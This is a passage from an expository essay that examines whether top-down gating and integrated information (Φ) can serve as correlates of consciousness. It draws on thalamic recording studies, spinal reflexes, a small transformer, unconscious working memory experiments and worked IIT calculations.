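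The test they proposed for their three correlates has a similar problem. They planned to run their imitation-learning robot's reasoning on the same mechanisms, and for this they built a "neural virtual machine", a set of neural networks that people can program much like an ordinary computer. It has a learning rule that erases one item while storing another.

Success would show that the mechanisms are powerful, but the researchers designed the machine to be capable of universal computation, meaning that with enough memory it could in principle run any program. That includes a program that imitates the pupil's reflex to light, which Reggia and colleagues give as an example of unconscious processing. So the more general the three mechanisms turn out to be, the harder it is to believe that they occur only with consciousness. A natural reply is that it matters what the gates are used for, but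 this reply relies mostly on the concepts of "working memory" and "goal", and little on gating.

### The thalamus and the contents of perception

The thalamus consists of many clusters of cells called nuclei. Some relay signals from the senses to particular areas of the cortex, while the intralaminar nuclei have more widespread connections and help to keep the cortex aroused. In *Thalamus and consciousness*, Cacciatore, Magnani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 studies of people and animals. Of the 346 findings in these studies about particular nuclei or groups of nuclei, 284 supported a link with consciousness, arousal or wakefulness. The intralaminar group had the most supporting evidence. However, about 100 of the studies involved anaesthetised animals or patients with disorders of consciousness after brain damage. Those studies are mainly evidence about what keeps a person or animal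 conscious at all, rather than about whether the thalamus helps to determine why someone who is awake sees one faint pattern and misses the next.

Zepeng Fang and colleagues investigated this in a 2025 study in *Science*, which Neuroscience News summarises in *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*. They recorded brain activity from five patients who had electrodes in their brains because of chronic headaches that drugs did not relieve. The patients looked for striped patterns so faint that they saw some and missed others. They answered with eye movements, which the researchers matched between seen and unseen trials to make it less likely that differences in brain activity came from the act of answering.

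Activity that distinguished seen from unseen patterns appeared earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. As a patient became conscious of a pattern, the thalamus and prefrontal cortex briefly synchronised. A slow rhythm in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, at 2 to 8 cycles per second, appeared to drive this synchrony, and the strength of prefrontal activity rose and fell with it. Using activity in these nuclei and the lateral prefrontal cortex, the researchers were more accurate at telling whether a patient had seen the pattern than at telling its contrast or the direction of the eye movement.

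They concluded that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate that modulates the prefrontal cortex when conscious perception emerges. An earlier preprint, *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception*, went further and gave these nuclei, rather than the prefrontal cortex, the "decisive" role. The abstract of the published paper drops that contrast and says the interaction between the two "may play an essential role".

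### Whether the thalamus really acts as a gate

One can test a gate in an artificial network by setting it to 0 and checking that the signal stops. Fang and colleagues recorded activity without changing it, so their case depends on timing and synchrony. A gate in the thalamus would explain both, but so would a third area that sent signals to the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, if the signals reached the thalamus first.

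The visual cortex is an obvious possibility, but the study did not record from it. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) review studies that recorded from inside the human brain. They date the thalamic difference between seen and unseen patterns to as early as 200 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. In another study they review, parts of the visual cortex responded differently to recognised and unrecognised pictures from about 150 milliseconds. Comparing these times is risky because the experiments used different pictures and tasks. Still, whether a picture is seen may be partly settled in the visual cortex before the thalamus shows any difference, in which case the thalamus would be passing on a result it did not determine.

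The matched eye movements remove one alternative explanation but leave others. A patient who sees a pattern may also pay more attention to it, remember it and decide how to answer. Researchers usually separate these consequences from perception by adding a condition in which participants don't report anything, but the study had no such condition. This matters because the proposed gate leads to the prefrontal cortex. In their own experiment with 29 patients, Stockart and colleagues looked for brain activity that distinguished seen from unseen faces when patients reported them, and that also tracked the faces' intensity when patients reported nothing. They found it in the ventral visual cortex but not in the parietal or frontal cortex. Not finding it there is weak evidence that it is absent. But if some of the prefrontal activity comes from reporting, a thalamic gate on that activity could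 control what people report rather than what they experience.

Other recordings suggest that the thalamic signal is real. A review by Stockart and colleagues describes a study of seven patients in which the intralaminar thalamus responded to faces the patients saw but not to those they missed, starting at about 250 milliseconds. One patient showed a similar response to sounds. The reviewers say that the medial and intralaminar nuclei "appear to act as a gate", but add that more research is needed to determine whether such signals belong to consciousness itself or to what comes before or after it. That caveat seems to me to undercut their description of the nuclei as a gate.

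Stimulation can provide stronger evidence than recording. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers tried to recognise barely visible objects while researchers aimed weak ultrasound at one of four parts of the thalamus. One setting, applied to the front lower part, improved the volunteers' sensitivity, which is their ability to distinguish a signal from noise. This measure is separate from how willing people are to say that they saw something, so a change in that willingness can't easily explain the improvement.

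This is good evidence that the thalamus affects perception, but it does not confirm the gate that Fang and colleagues proposed. The effective target was the ventroanterior thalamus, whereas they found their strongest signals in the intralaminar and medial nuclei and weaker ones in the ventral nuclei. Sensitivity could also rise because the signal is clearer, without any gate opening or closing. Better discrimination is also not the same as more experience, as the dispute over blindsight shows. The same ultrasound setting made volunteers worse at categorising objects wherever the researchers aimed it, so some of its effects were not specific to one part of the thalamus.

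In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in patients who were awake during brain surgery and had to say whether they felt a weak vibration on the palm. Of 35 neurons in the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus, which is part of the basal ganglia, 8 fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the vibration. Six of the 8 fired more when the patient missed it. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the subthalamic nucleus raises the amount of evidence the brain needs before a touch becomes conscious, and so belongs to a network that gates conscious access. This is tentative because they recorded so few neurons, and the same activity could instead raise the amount of evidence a patient needs before saying they felt it.

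### How the two proposals are related

In both proposals, one part of the brain controls whether another can use a piece of information. The two mechanisms may share some anatomy, since the gate in O'Reilly and Frank's model of working memory also works through the thalamus.

But the two gates have different functions. Top-down gating serves a goal and acts on information in working memory, much of which is presumably already conscious. The thalamic gate would act on a percept before it becomes conscious, and it need not serve any goal. For example, a person can become aware of a sudden flash while trying to concentrate on something else. They could also forget the flash at once, which would involve the thalamic gate but hardly any top-down gating. Evidence for a thalamic gate is therefore not evidence that top-down gating of working memory accompanies consciousness, and a case of unconscious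 working memory would not count against the thalamic proposal.

The proposals also differ in how they could apply to machines. Reggia and colleagues describe a computation that could run on any hardware. Fang and colleagues describe the behaviour of particular nuclei in the human brain, which is a claim about a neural correlate. Turning it into a claim about a computational correlate would require specifying what those nuclei compute, and "gating" is too general an answer.

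One difficulty with treating gating as a correlate of consciousness is that a gate operates when it blocks a signal as well as when it lets one through. If the thalamus gates perception, it does so whether or not a patient sees the pattern on a given trial. Gating would then occur with both conscious and unconscious perception, so only the gate's open state, or whatever happens beyond the gate, could be the correlate.

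## Gating in spinal cords, machines and unconscious thought

Gates also operate in the spinal cord. When a walking cat catches the top of its foot on an obstacle, its response depends on where the leg is in the step. If the leg is swinging forward, the cat alters the leg's path and puts more weight on the opposite side. If the foot is on the ground, the same touch makes the cat keep that leg straight, because bending it could make the cat fall. *A sensory signal related to left-right symmetry* describes how researchers can produce both responses by stimulating the nerve from the top of the foot. Since the input is the same each time, the difference in response must arise inside the animal.

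The cat doesn't need its brain for this. The correction during the swing also occurs in cats after researchers have cut the spinal cord, and Forssberg, Grillner and Rossignol reported in 1975 that the switch between the two responses survives the cut as well. Circuits in the cord generate the basic rhythm of walking, and the phase of this rhythm determines which muscles the touch affects. If *s* is the touch signal and φ is the phase of the step, a simple description is

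$$\text{flexors receive } g_F(\varphi) \times s \qquad\qquad \text{extensors receive } g_E(\varphi) \times s$$

Flexors bend the leg and extensors straighten it. The gate *g_F* is open during the swing and shut while the foot is on the ground, and *g_E* does the reverse.

The cord might achieve the same result by addition. Suppose the cells driving the flexors fire when their total input exceeds 10. The walking rhythm gives them 8 during the swing and nothing while the foot is down, and a touch adds 5. A touch therefore brings the total to 13 during the swing, which makes the cells fire, but only to 5 while the foot is down. This is gating in the broad sense, because the rhythm controls whether a touch has any effect, but not in the stricter sense, which requires the gate to multiply the signal.

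A cat with a severed spinal cord may well be conscious, since its brain still works. But its brain has lost contact with the circuits that move its hind legs, so its experience can't depend on the gates in those circuits. A defender of gating could reply, as with the lamprey, that a correlate only has to hold within an otherwise normal nervous system. This reply is less convincing here, because healthy people also correct a stumble in this way. Someone deep in conversation can walk hundreds of steps without attending to them, and their reflexes presumably change with each step.

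The spinal cord also gates pain. *Defining populations of dorsal horn interneurons* traces current models of this gating to Melzack and Wall's gate control theory, in which a spinal circuit influences how pain signals reach the brain. Inhibitory cells act directly on the endings of the thick and thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the body, so they can weaken a signal before the cord passes it on.

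Experimenters have opened this gate on purpose. *Development and characterization of a Gucy2d-cre mouse* reports that destroying spinal cells that produce dynorphin makes harmless touch painful and increases scratching. *Spinal Inhibitory Interneurons* reports that activating the same cells reduces itch. *Glycine Inhibitory Dysfunction Turns Touch into Pain through PKCgamma Interneurons* found a circuit in the rat spinal cord that is normally inactive but makes touch painful when it loses its inhibition. These interventions are stronger evidence for a gate than the recordings from the thalamus, because Fang and colleagues observed activity there without changing it.

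Spinal circuits affect which pain signals reach the brain, but there is no sign that experience accompanies the gating itself. An eyelid similarly changes what a person sees when it closes, though seeing doesn't happen in the eyelid. The fact that pain is conscious therefore doesn't make the pain gate evidence that gating is a correlate of consciousness.

### Gating in a small transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose main mechanism is attention. For each item in a sequence, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the query of the current item *i* with the key of each available item *j*. The better they match, the more of that item's value it uses. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

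$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Two items with match scores of 4 and 0 have weights α of about 0.98 and 0.02. Each weight multiplies every number in a value equally, so it is more like a gate on a whole module in GALIS than like the separate gates on the cells of an LSTM layer.

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, investigated whether a transformer would learn to use attention as people use the gates on working memory. Their network had two layers with two attention heads each, where a head is one set of queries, keys and values. It had to keep track of two memory registers. At each step, it received an instruction, the name of a register and a symbol, and had to decide whether the symbol matched the one in that register. If the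 instruction was "store", the new symbol then replaced the old one. Suppose that register 0 starts with K and register 1 with M:

| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store | 0 | P | Different | P | M |
| 2 | Ignore | 1 | P | Different | P | M |
| 3 | Store | 1 | T | Different | P | T |
| 4 | Ignore | 0 | P | Same | P | T |

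In step 2, P is already in memory but in the wrong register, so remembering which symbols have appeared isn't enough. One shortcut is to answer "same" whenever the sequence contains an instruction to store that symbol in that register, even if another symbol has since replaced it. This gives the right answer 80% of the time. After training on 100,000 sequences, repeated 60 times, the model the researchers chose to analyse made no mistakes on the test.

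The second layer of this model had learned to find the item most recently stored in the relevant register. Items marked "store" received 86.8% of its attention and items marked "ignore" only 0.4%. To test whether the keys caused this, the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" and copied only the resulting change in that item's key into the original network. Attention moved away from the item every time, as if an input gate had closed. They then changed the register specified by the query. Attention moved to the item in the other register and the model's answer changed to match, as expected of an output gate.

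Nobody had designed the network to gate its memory in this way, although attention supplied the multiplication. Gating was not the only solution, however. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models from different random starting points. Five made no mistakes, and three of those quickly learned to pass both tests for gating. The other 15 answered at least 94% of the questions correctly, but many failed the tests for gating, with scores as low as 49%. Some of them may have used less robust strategies.

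The resemblance to human working memory is also limited. In O'Reilly and Frank's model, a closed input gate keeps an item out of memory, whereas the transformer can access every item in the sequence and has learned not to retrieve some of them. Traylor and colleagues acknowledge that this unlimited access makes transformers poor models of how people process sequences.

Few people would think a network with four attention heads has experiences because it can tell whether two symbols match. That makes it a clearer counterexample than a large language model, which uses the same mechanism but has far more complex abilities. An experiment on a two-layer network can't show whether large models learn the same kind of gating.

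### GALIS has the proposed correlate

GALIS is a harder case for Reggia and colleagues because it has the top-down gating they propose as a correlate of consciousness, yet its designers don't claim it is conscious. They compare such models to a simulation of a nuclear reactor, which doesn't make the computer radioactive.

A simulated gate does control a signal, just as a simulated pocket calculator does add, so the comparison with a simulated reactor, which doesn't split any atoms, doesn't help much. Reggia and colleagues don't require any particular hardware, so GALIS has top-down gating rather than an imitation of it. So either GALIS is conscious when it plays cards, or top-down gating fails the exclusivity condition.

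One response is to restrict the claim to minds that have both conscious and unconscious activity. That would exclude GALIS, but it would also make the correlate useless as a test for machines. Another is to defend only the claim about access consciousness. GALIS uses the contents of its memory to choose cards, so it arguably has access consciousness in a thin sense and would not be a counterexample to that claim.

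### Memory for targets that people report not seeing

Experiments on people avoid the difficulty of judging whether a machine is conscious. They also bear on whether people are conscious of what they hold in working memory, which the argument for top-down gating assumes.

*Working Memory and Consciousness* describes four experiments that Soto and colleagues published in 2011. Participants had to remember the tilt of a striped patch that a mask made hard to see, then compare it with the tilt of a second patch several seconds later. They also rated the visibility of the first patch from 1 (not seen at all) to 4. Even on trials rated 1, they chose correctly more often than the 50% expected from guessing in all four experiments, including those with a distracting image or a 5-second delay.

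Critics suggest that the participants were using fragile visual short-term memory, a store distinct from working memory. They point out that performance didn't decline with delays of up to 5 seconds, whereas working memory seems to start losing information after about 4. I don't find this very persuasive, because five seconds is barely longer than four and performance that starts close to chance has little room to fall.

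A second line of research used targets that could appear in many places. In a 2017 experiment in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, 21 participants saw either one or five digits to remember. A target then flashed briefly, followed by a mask. Either immediately or 4 seconds later, they indicated where the target had been, recalled the digits and rated how visible the target was. They chose its exact position on 77.8% of the trials in which they reported seeing it and 25.6% of those in which they reported not seeing it, compared with 5% for guessing.

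The digits were meant to occupy conscious working memory, which can hold about four separate items. Memory for unseen targets withstood both this load and the delay, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the same resources. But the load may not have been very heavy, since participants still recalled five digits in the right order 89.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for one.

The more serious worry is that some of the "unseen" targets weren't entirely unseen. Suppose that participants had glimpsed the target on a fraction *p* of these trials and did as well on them as when they reported seeing it, while guessing on the rest. Then

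$$0.778p + 0.05(1 - p) = 0.256$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.28. So the whole result could arise if participants denied seeing a target that they had seen on just over a quarter of these trials. That would be a lot of careless mistakes, but it isn't implausible for people who are reluctant to call a faint impression "seen".

The researchers found no reliable relationship between how well participants detected the target and how well they did on unseen trials. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because with about 20 people a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

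Participants may also have had an immediate hunch about the target's position without seeing it, and then consciously remembered the hunch. In that case the perception would be unconscious, but the memory would not. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) asked 38 participants to remember two positions that flashed one after the other, and to report both the positions and their order after 2.5 seconds. They concluded that people can retain the order without awareness. This result makes the hunch explanation a little less likely, though still possible, because participants would need two hunches in the right order.

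Even if these memories are unconscious, the gating that created them may have been conscious. The participants knew they had to remember a target and roughly when it would appear, so they could have opened the gate to working memory then and let in whatever arrived. The gating would have served a conscious goal even though it stored something unconscious. A better test would be whether people can replace one unseen item while protecting another, as Traylor and colleagues' transformer did with its two registers.

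The memory experiments may be a bigger problem for another of Reggia and colleagues' candidates, very fast weight change. They cite evidence that rapid changes in the connections between neurons support working memory. Such changes are also an obvious way to store an unseen target without sustained activity. If the brain uses them for that, they can occur without awareness of what they store.

### Unseen signals to stop

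In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues describe research on whether an unseen signal can make people begin to stop an action. In a 2008 experiment, 15 students had to press a button as soon as a black ring appeared, unless a grey circle came first. The circle lasted 17 milliseconds. The students could see it if there was a short gap before the ring, but not if the ring followed at once. When they later had to say whether a hidden circle had been present, they were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

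During the main task, the students withheld their response slightly more often after a hidden circle than when there was no circle, but the effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). There is stronger but indirect evidence that hidden circles also slowed responses. Another 15 students had to stop for a cross, so the circle meant nothing to them. A hidden circle made these students respond faster, but the students who had to stop for the circle showed no reliable speed-up. Van Gaal and colleagues infer that the hidden circle triggered some inhibition in the latter group that counteracted this speed-up.

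Scalp recordings support this interpretation. Between about 310 and 420 milliseconds after the ring appeared, hidden circles changed activity over the front of the brain, but only in students who had to stop for them. Those with a larger change tended to respond more slowly after a hidden circle.

The researchers introduced the word "STOP" as a hidden signal in *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009) and used it again in a later experiment. Nineteen students pressed a left or right button according to an arrow, but had to cancel the response if "STOP" followed the arrow. If another word followed, they still had to respond. The researchers adjusted the timing so that the students stopped about half the time when they could see "STOP". When strings of letters hid it, they rarely stopped, but they did respond more slowly.

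Visible and hidden stop signals produced some of the same brain activity. An early response, the N2, was related to how efficiently students stopped when the word was visible and how much they slowed down when it was hidden. A later response, the P3, was much weaker and briefer for hidden words. *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010) used brain scans and found that hidden signals could also activate frontal areas involved in inhibition. The more active these areas were, the more people slowed down.

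*Consciousness and cognitive control* describes the inhibition needed to stop a prepared movement as a cognitive veto. This veto resembles closing the gate on pointing in GALIS, except that an unseen signal usually closes the gate only partway.

The evidence that people were unaware of the signal is better here than in the memory experiments. Besides recording what the students said they saw, the 2008 study found that they could not reliably detect the circle when forced to choose. Students who were slightly better at detecting it stopped less often, though they should have stopped more often if occasional glimpses explained the effect. But that correlation comes from only 15 people, and the visibility tests came after the main task, so they don't measure what each student saw during it.

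It is less clear that the hidden signals triggered control rather than a habit. Hidden stop signals had a larger effect with practice, which is why van Gaal and colleagues waited until the second session to record brain activity. The students may have consciously learned to associate a word with stopping, and the word then triggered that association automatically. *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* reports an experiment that makes this less likely. The meaning of the hidden signals changed from trial to trial, yet signals that currently meant "don't respond" produced a larger N2 and P3 than signals that meant "respond". A long-established habit couldn't explain that, although participants did need to know the current rule.

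Other researchers have since adopted the task. *Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes*, for example, uses the slowing after hidden signals to compare the two groups. This shows that the measure has become accepted, but it doesn't independently test whether the original effect is real.

Hidden signals may also influence which task people prepare for. In *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007), volunteers were told to judge either the sound or the meaning of an upcoming word. On some trials, a visual prime prompted them to prepare for the wrong judgement, and they performed worse. The researchers took the effect to be unconscious. The effect goes further than withholding a movement, because choosing a task is a central job of an executive system. GALIS has a similar gate that determines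 when its control module switches to another set of instructions.

### Which counterexamples survive a narrower definition

Reggia and colleagues can exclude many of these cases by insisting that only top-down gating counts, meaning that an executive system must control working memory in pursuit of a goal. The cases differ in how far they meet those conditions:

| Case | Does gating control working memory? | Does it serve a goal of an executive system? |
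|---|---|---|
| Spinal reflexes and pain | No | No |
| Small transformer | Yes, in a loose sense | Debatable |
| GALIS | Yes | Yes |
| Memory for unseen targets | Probably | Yes |
| Unseen signals to stop | No, it controls movement | Yes |
| Unseen prompts to change task | Possibly | Yes |

The spinal cases no longer qualify, which seems fair because the proposal was never about reflexes. The transformer is harder to classify. It has no separate control module, and its instructions to store or ignore come from outside. But GALIS also received its instructions from its designers, and the transformer at least learned for itself how to carry out the task. To exclude the transformer and keep GALIS, one would need to say what makes something an executive system, other than its designers having drawn it as a separate box.

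GALIS meets every condition because it was the model for the proposal, so narrowing the definition in this way can't exclude it. Anyone confident that GALIS has no experiences should conclude that top-down gating is not sufficient for phenomenal consciousness.

Whether the human cases are counterexamples depends on what a person must be conscious of when top-down gating occurs. If it is the information the gate lets into working memory, memory for unseen targets is a counterexample, provided the memories really are unconscious. If it is the signal that opens or closes the gate, the best candidate is the hidden prompts to change task, because they seem to affect the executive system directly. The hidden stop signals provide similar evidence about movement, but not about working memory.

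A defender could instead say that the person only has to be conscious of the goal. None of the experiments contradicts this, since all the participants knew what they were trying to do. But a driver who steers without noticing also knows where she is going, and that doesn't make the steering conscious. Limiting the claim to working memory excludes the steering, but storing an unseen target would still count as conscious activity simply because the participant had agreed to remember it.

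## How integrated information is defined and calculated

Integrated information is a quantity, written Φ (phi), rather than a mechanism like a gate. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the psychiatrist Tononi (2004) based it on two observations about experience.

The first is that each experience is one of an enormous number of possible ones. A person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, can both tell whether a screen is light or dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so entering one of them yields 1 bit of information, the same as a coin toss. But the person could also have seen any frame of any film on that screen. Seeing plain light rules out all those frames, so it yields far more information.

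Having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. A camera whose sensor contains a million photodiodes has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Tononi's second observation is that experience is unified, and the camera's sensor is not. Its photodiodes don't affect one another, so separating them all wouldn't change the camera's performance. A person can't split an experience this way, for example by seeing an object's colour separately from its shape. Tononi concluded that consciousness is the capacity of a system to integrate information.

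"Integrating information" often just means combining it. A fire alarm that sounds only when it detects both smoke and heat integrates information in this loose sense. *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* explains that Φ is stricter, because it excludes any information the parts would generate if they were causally independent. The alarm's sensors affect its bell, but the bell doesn't affect the sensors. In later versions of integrated information theory (IIT), such a one-way system has a Φ of zero. Evidence that a process combines information is therefore not evidence that it has any Φ.

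### The 2004 procedure

Tononi's original method finds the place where a system is easiest to divide:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that every pattern A could send is equally likely, and measure how much B's response depends on the pattern.
3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and find the division with the weakest interaction. Φ is the total for that division.

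The measure in step 2 is the effective information from A to B:

$$EI(A \to B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A unit that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. *H*(A,B) is the entropy of the two parts together, which is lower than the sum of their separate entropies if knowing the state of one part reveals something about the other.

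Because the noise in A is random, B can match it only if A affects B. Without the noise, A and B might be active together because something else drives both. The noise also makes A send every possible pattern, including those it would rarely send on its own.

### Three systems with two units

The smallest systems have two units, each either on or off, and only one possible cut. In the first system, units A and B each copy the other's previous state. Random noise in A has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does B, which copies it. Because B always matches the noise, their joint entropy is also 1 bit. The effective information from A to B is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit from B to A, so Φ is 2 bits.

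In the second system, each unit copies only itself. Like the first pair, this one has four possible states, but noise in one unit doesn't affect the other. Φ is therefore 0, as it would be for two photodiodes in a camera. In the third system, B copies A, and A's state comes from outside the pair.

| System | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Φ in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
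| Each unit copies only itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The third result may seem odd, since A would behave the same way if B did not exist. But Tononi's own examples confirm that his measure gives one-way systems a positive value. He analysed a chain of four elements, and another system in which one element sends signals to three others. Both have a Φ of 10 bits, although no signal ever returns to its source. (His elements are not simple on-off units, which is why the values are so much larger.)

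Larger systems have more than one possible cut. Suppose that four units, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each copies the one before it. There are seven ways to divide them in two, but because the ring is symmetrical they fall into three types:

| Cut | Total effective information | Most the smaller part can hold | Total divided by this maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from BCD | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
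| AB from CD | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| AC from BD | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 |

Tononi used the last column to choose the weakest cut. Otherwise, cuts that isolate a single unit would tend to look weak simply because one unit can't exchange much information. Here the weakest cut separates AB from CD, and Φ is the total for that cut before division, 2 bits. The ring has twice as many units as the first pair but doesn't integrate any more information.

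To decide which units belong together, Tononi calculated Φ for every group of units in a system and discarded any group that was part of a larger one with a higher Φ. He called the remaining groups complexes and took each to be a subject of experience. In the ring, two neighbouring units have a Φ of just 1 bit, so the whole ring is the only complex.

### Axioms and postulates

Later versions of the theory start from a longer list of claims about experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented a version known as IIT 3.0. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, revised it. Both begin with axioms, which are meant to be self-evident truths about every experience. They then translate each axiom into a postulate, which says what a physical system must be like to have experiences.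 The 2023 version has six:

| Axiom | What it says about experience | What the postulate requires of a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for itself | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | The system's current state picks out a particular cause and effect |
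| Integration | It is a whole | The whole does this in a way that separate parts could not |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | One definite set of units is responsible |
| Composition | It has a structure | Subsets of the units have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

The 2014 list is similar but has no separate axiom of intrinsicality.

According to *System Integrated Information*, the axioms should be true of every conceivable experience and leave out nothing essential. A sense of self is not among them because Albantakis and colleagues think people can conceive of experiences without one and can have such experiences in dreams or through meditation. If they are right, a self-model can't be necessary for consciousness.

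In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) regard the exclusion axiom as a reasonable assumption, but not one that introspection makes obvious.

The postulates don't follow logically from the axioms, even if all the axioms are true. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation". They also say that their measure of information is the only one consistent with the postulates. But Barrett and colleagues point out that supporters would still have to prove that no other complete procedure fits the axioms.

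### Causes and effects of the current state

The 2004 measure describes what a system could do across all its possible states. IIT 3.0 is instead calculated for the system's current state, using the information that state provides about the previous and next states.

A unit that turns on only if three other units were all on carries much more information about its causes when it is on than when it is off. If it is on, just one of the eight possible earlier states of those units could have caused this, compared with seven if it is off.

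An inactive unit can still carry some information. Oizumi and colleagues analysed a ring of four copying units like the one above and found that it forms a complex even when every unit is off. One can infer from each unit's state that the one before it was off and that the next will be off. This would not be true of a broken unit that could never turn on. Φ therefore depends on how units would respond to one another and doesn't require them to be active.

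The more important change in IIT 3.0 is that a part of a system must have both causes and effects within the system, and its contribution can't exceed the weaker of the two. Oizumi and colleagues compare a one-way connection to an employee who transcribes the recording of a board meeting. The board affects the employee, but the employee isn't really part of the board because they can't give any feedback.

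To apply this rule, they cut connections in one direction at a time by replacing the signals with noise, then look for the cut that makes the least difference. In the third two-unit system, that cut blocks signals from B to A. B sends no signals to A, so the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero. The 2004 method added the two directions, giving 1 + 0 = 1 bit, while the new one effectively takes the weaker direction.

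Oizumi and colleagues give two examples that match the pairs above. In the one-way pair, a light detector sends a signal to an output unit and gets nothing back, so the two units form no complex. In the other pair, the detector has two light inputs and a third input from a "predictor" unit that copies the detector's state. The detector turns on if at least two of its three inputs are active. When exactly one light input is active, the detector turns on only if the predictor was on, so the two units copy each other. Oizumi and colleagues calculate a Φ of 1 for this pair and regard it as minimally conscious.

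The IIT 3.0 value can't be compared directly with the 2004 value of 2 bits. The newer Φ is on a different scale because it measures how far a cut changes the whole set of causes and effects that the units specify, alone and in combination.

Both versions are supposed to capture the unity of experience, but they give different results for the third pair. Oizumi and colleagues say that the need for signals in both directions follows from the axiom of integration. But this requires the further assumption that a one-way connection is too weak to unify two units.

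### Why feedforward systems have no Φ

The result for the one-way pair extends to feedforward networks of any size. The first layer of such a network has no causes inside the network, and the last has no effects inside it, so neither can belong to a complex. If we remove those layers, the same is true of the layers that are now first and last. Repeating this eliminates the entire network.

A feedforward network can behave like a recurrent one. Oizumi and colleagues built a small recurrent network that, in the state they show, contains a complex with a Φ of 0.76. They then designed a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps by passing a record of earlier states along chains of extra units. The feedforward network needs many more units and connections, and its Φ is zero.

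This makes Φ an unusual candidate for a computational correlate of consciousness, because two systems can compute the same outputs and still differ in Φ if their units affect one another differently. For example, the small transformer that learned to gate its memory passes signals in one direction, so as a network it has zero Φ. GALIS, the card-playing network, contains recurrent networks, so parts of it probably have nonzero Φ. However, IIT in its original form would apply the calculation to the physical computer running these networks, which could give a different answer.

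### The 2023 formula

IIT 4.0 keeps the one-way cuts but uses a new measure of information. For effects, it is

$$ii = p \times \log_2 \frac{p}{p_0}$$

where *p* is the probability that the system's current state leads to a particular next state, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of that next state if all current states are equally likely. A similar formula applies to causes.

Suppose A is on and B is off in the pair whose units copy each other. At the next step, A is certain to be off and B on, so *p* is 1. There are four equally likely states, so *p*<sub>0</sub> is ¼ and the result is 1 × log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2 bits. If each unit copied correctly only 90% of the time, *p* would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the result would fall to about 1.37 bits.

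The second pair, whose units copy only themselves, also scores 2 bits because its next state is equally certain. Cutting the connections between the units distinguishes the pairs. If noise replaces the signal from A to B in the first pair, B's next state becomes random and *p* falls from 1 to ½. Even the cut with the least effect lowers *p*, so the first pair has integrated information. The second pair has no connections between its units, so *p* stays at 1 and its integrated information is zero. In the third pair, cutting from B to A has no effect, so its integrated information is also zero.

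| System | 2004 | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 bits | 1 | Above 0 |
| Each unit copies only itself | 0 | 0 | 0 for the pair |
| B copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The second row includes the words "for the pair" because IIT 4.0 can also give a single unit a positive value, so each self-copying unit could be a complex on its own. IIT 3.0 excluded single units because they can't be divided.

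IIT 4.0 uses two easily confused numbers. Small φ measures how irreducible a system is to its parts, and it determines which units form a complex. Capital Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes, effects and overlaps within the complex. Albantakis and colleagues take Φ to be the quantity of consciousness.

### Only the maximum counts

In any large network, many overlapping groups of units have some integrated information. Under the exclusion rule, only the group with the most is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, one called *a* and the others *B* and *C*:

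| Group | φ | Does it form a complex? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.04 | No |
| *aB* | 0.17 | Yes |
| *aBC* | 0.13 | No |

Tononi's 2004 rule allowed complexes to overlap, which the later rule prevents. With these numbers, the 2004 rule would exclude *a* because it is part of *aB*, which has a higher value. But it would keep *aBC* because no larger group has a higher value, so *aB* and *aBC* would be two subjects of experience that share the units *a* and *B*.

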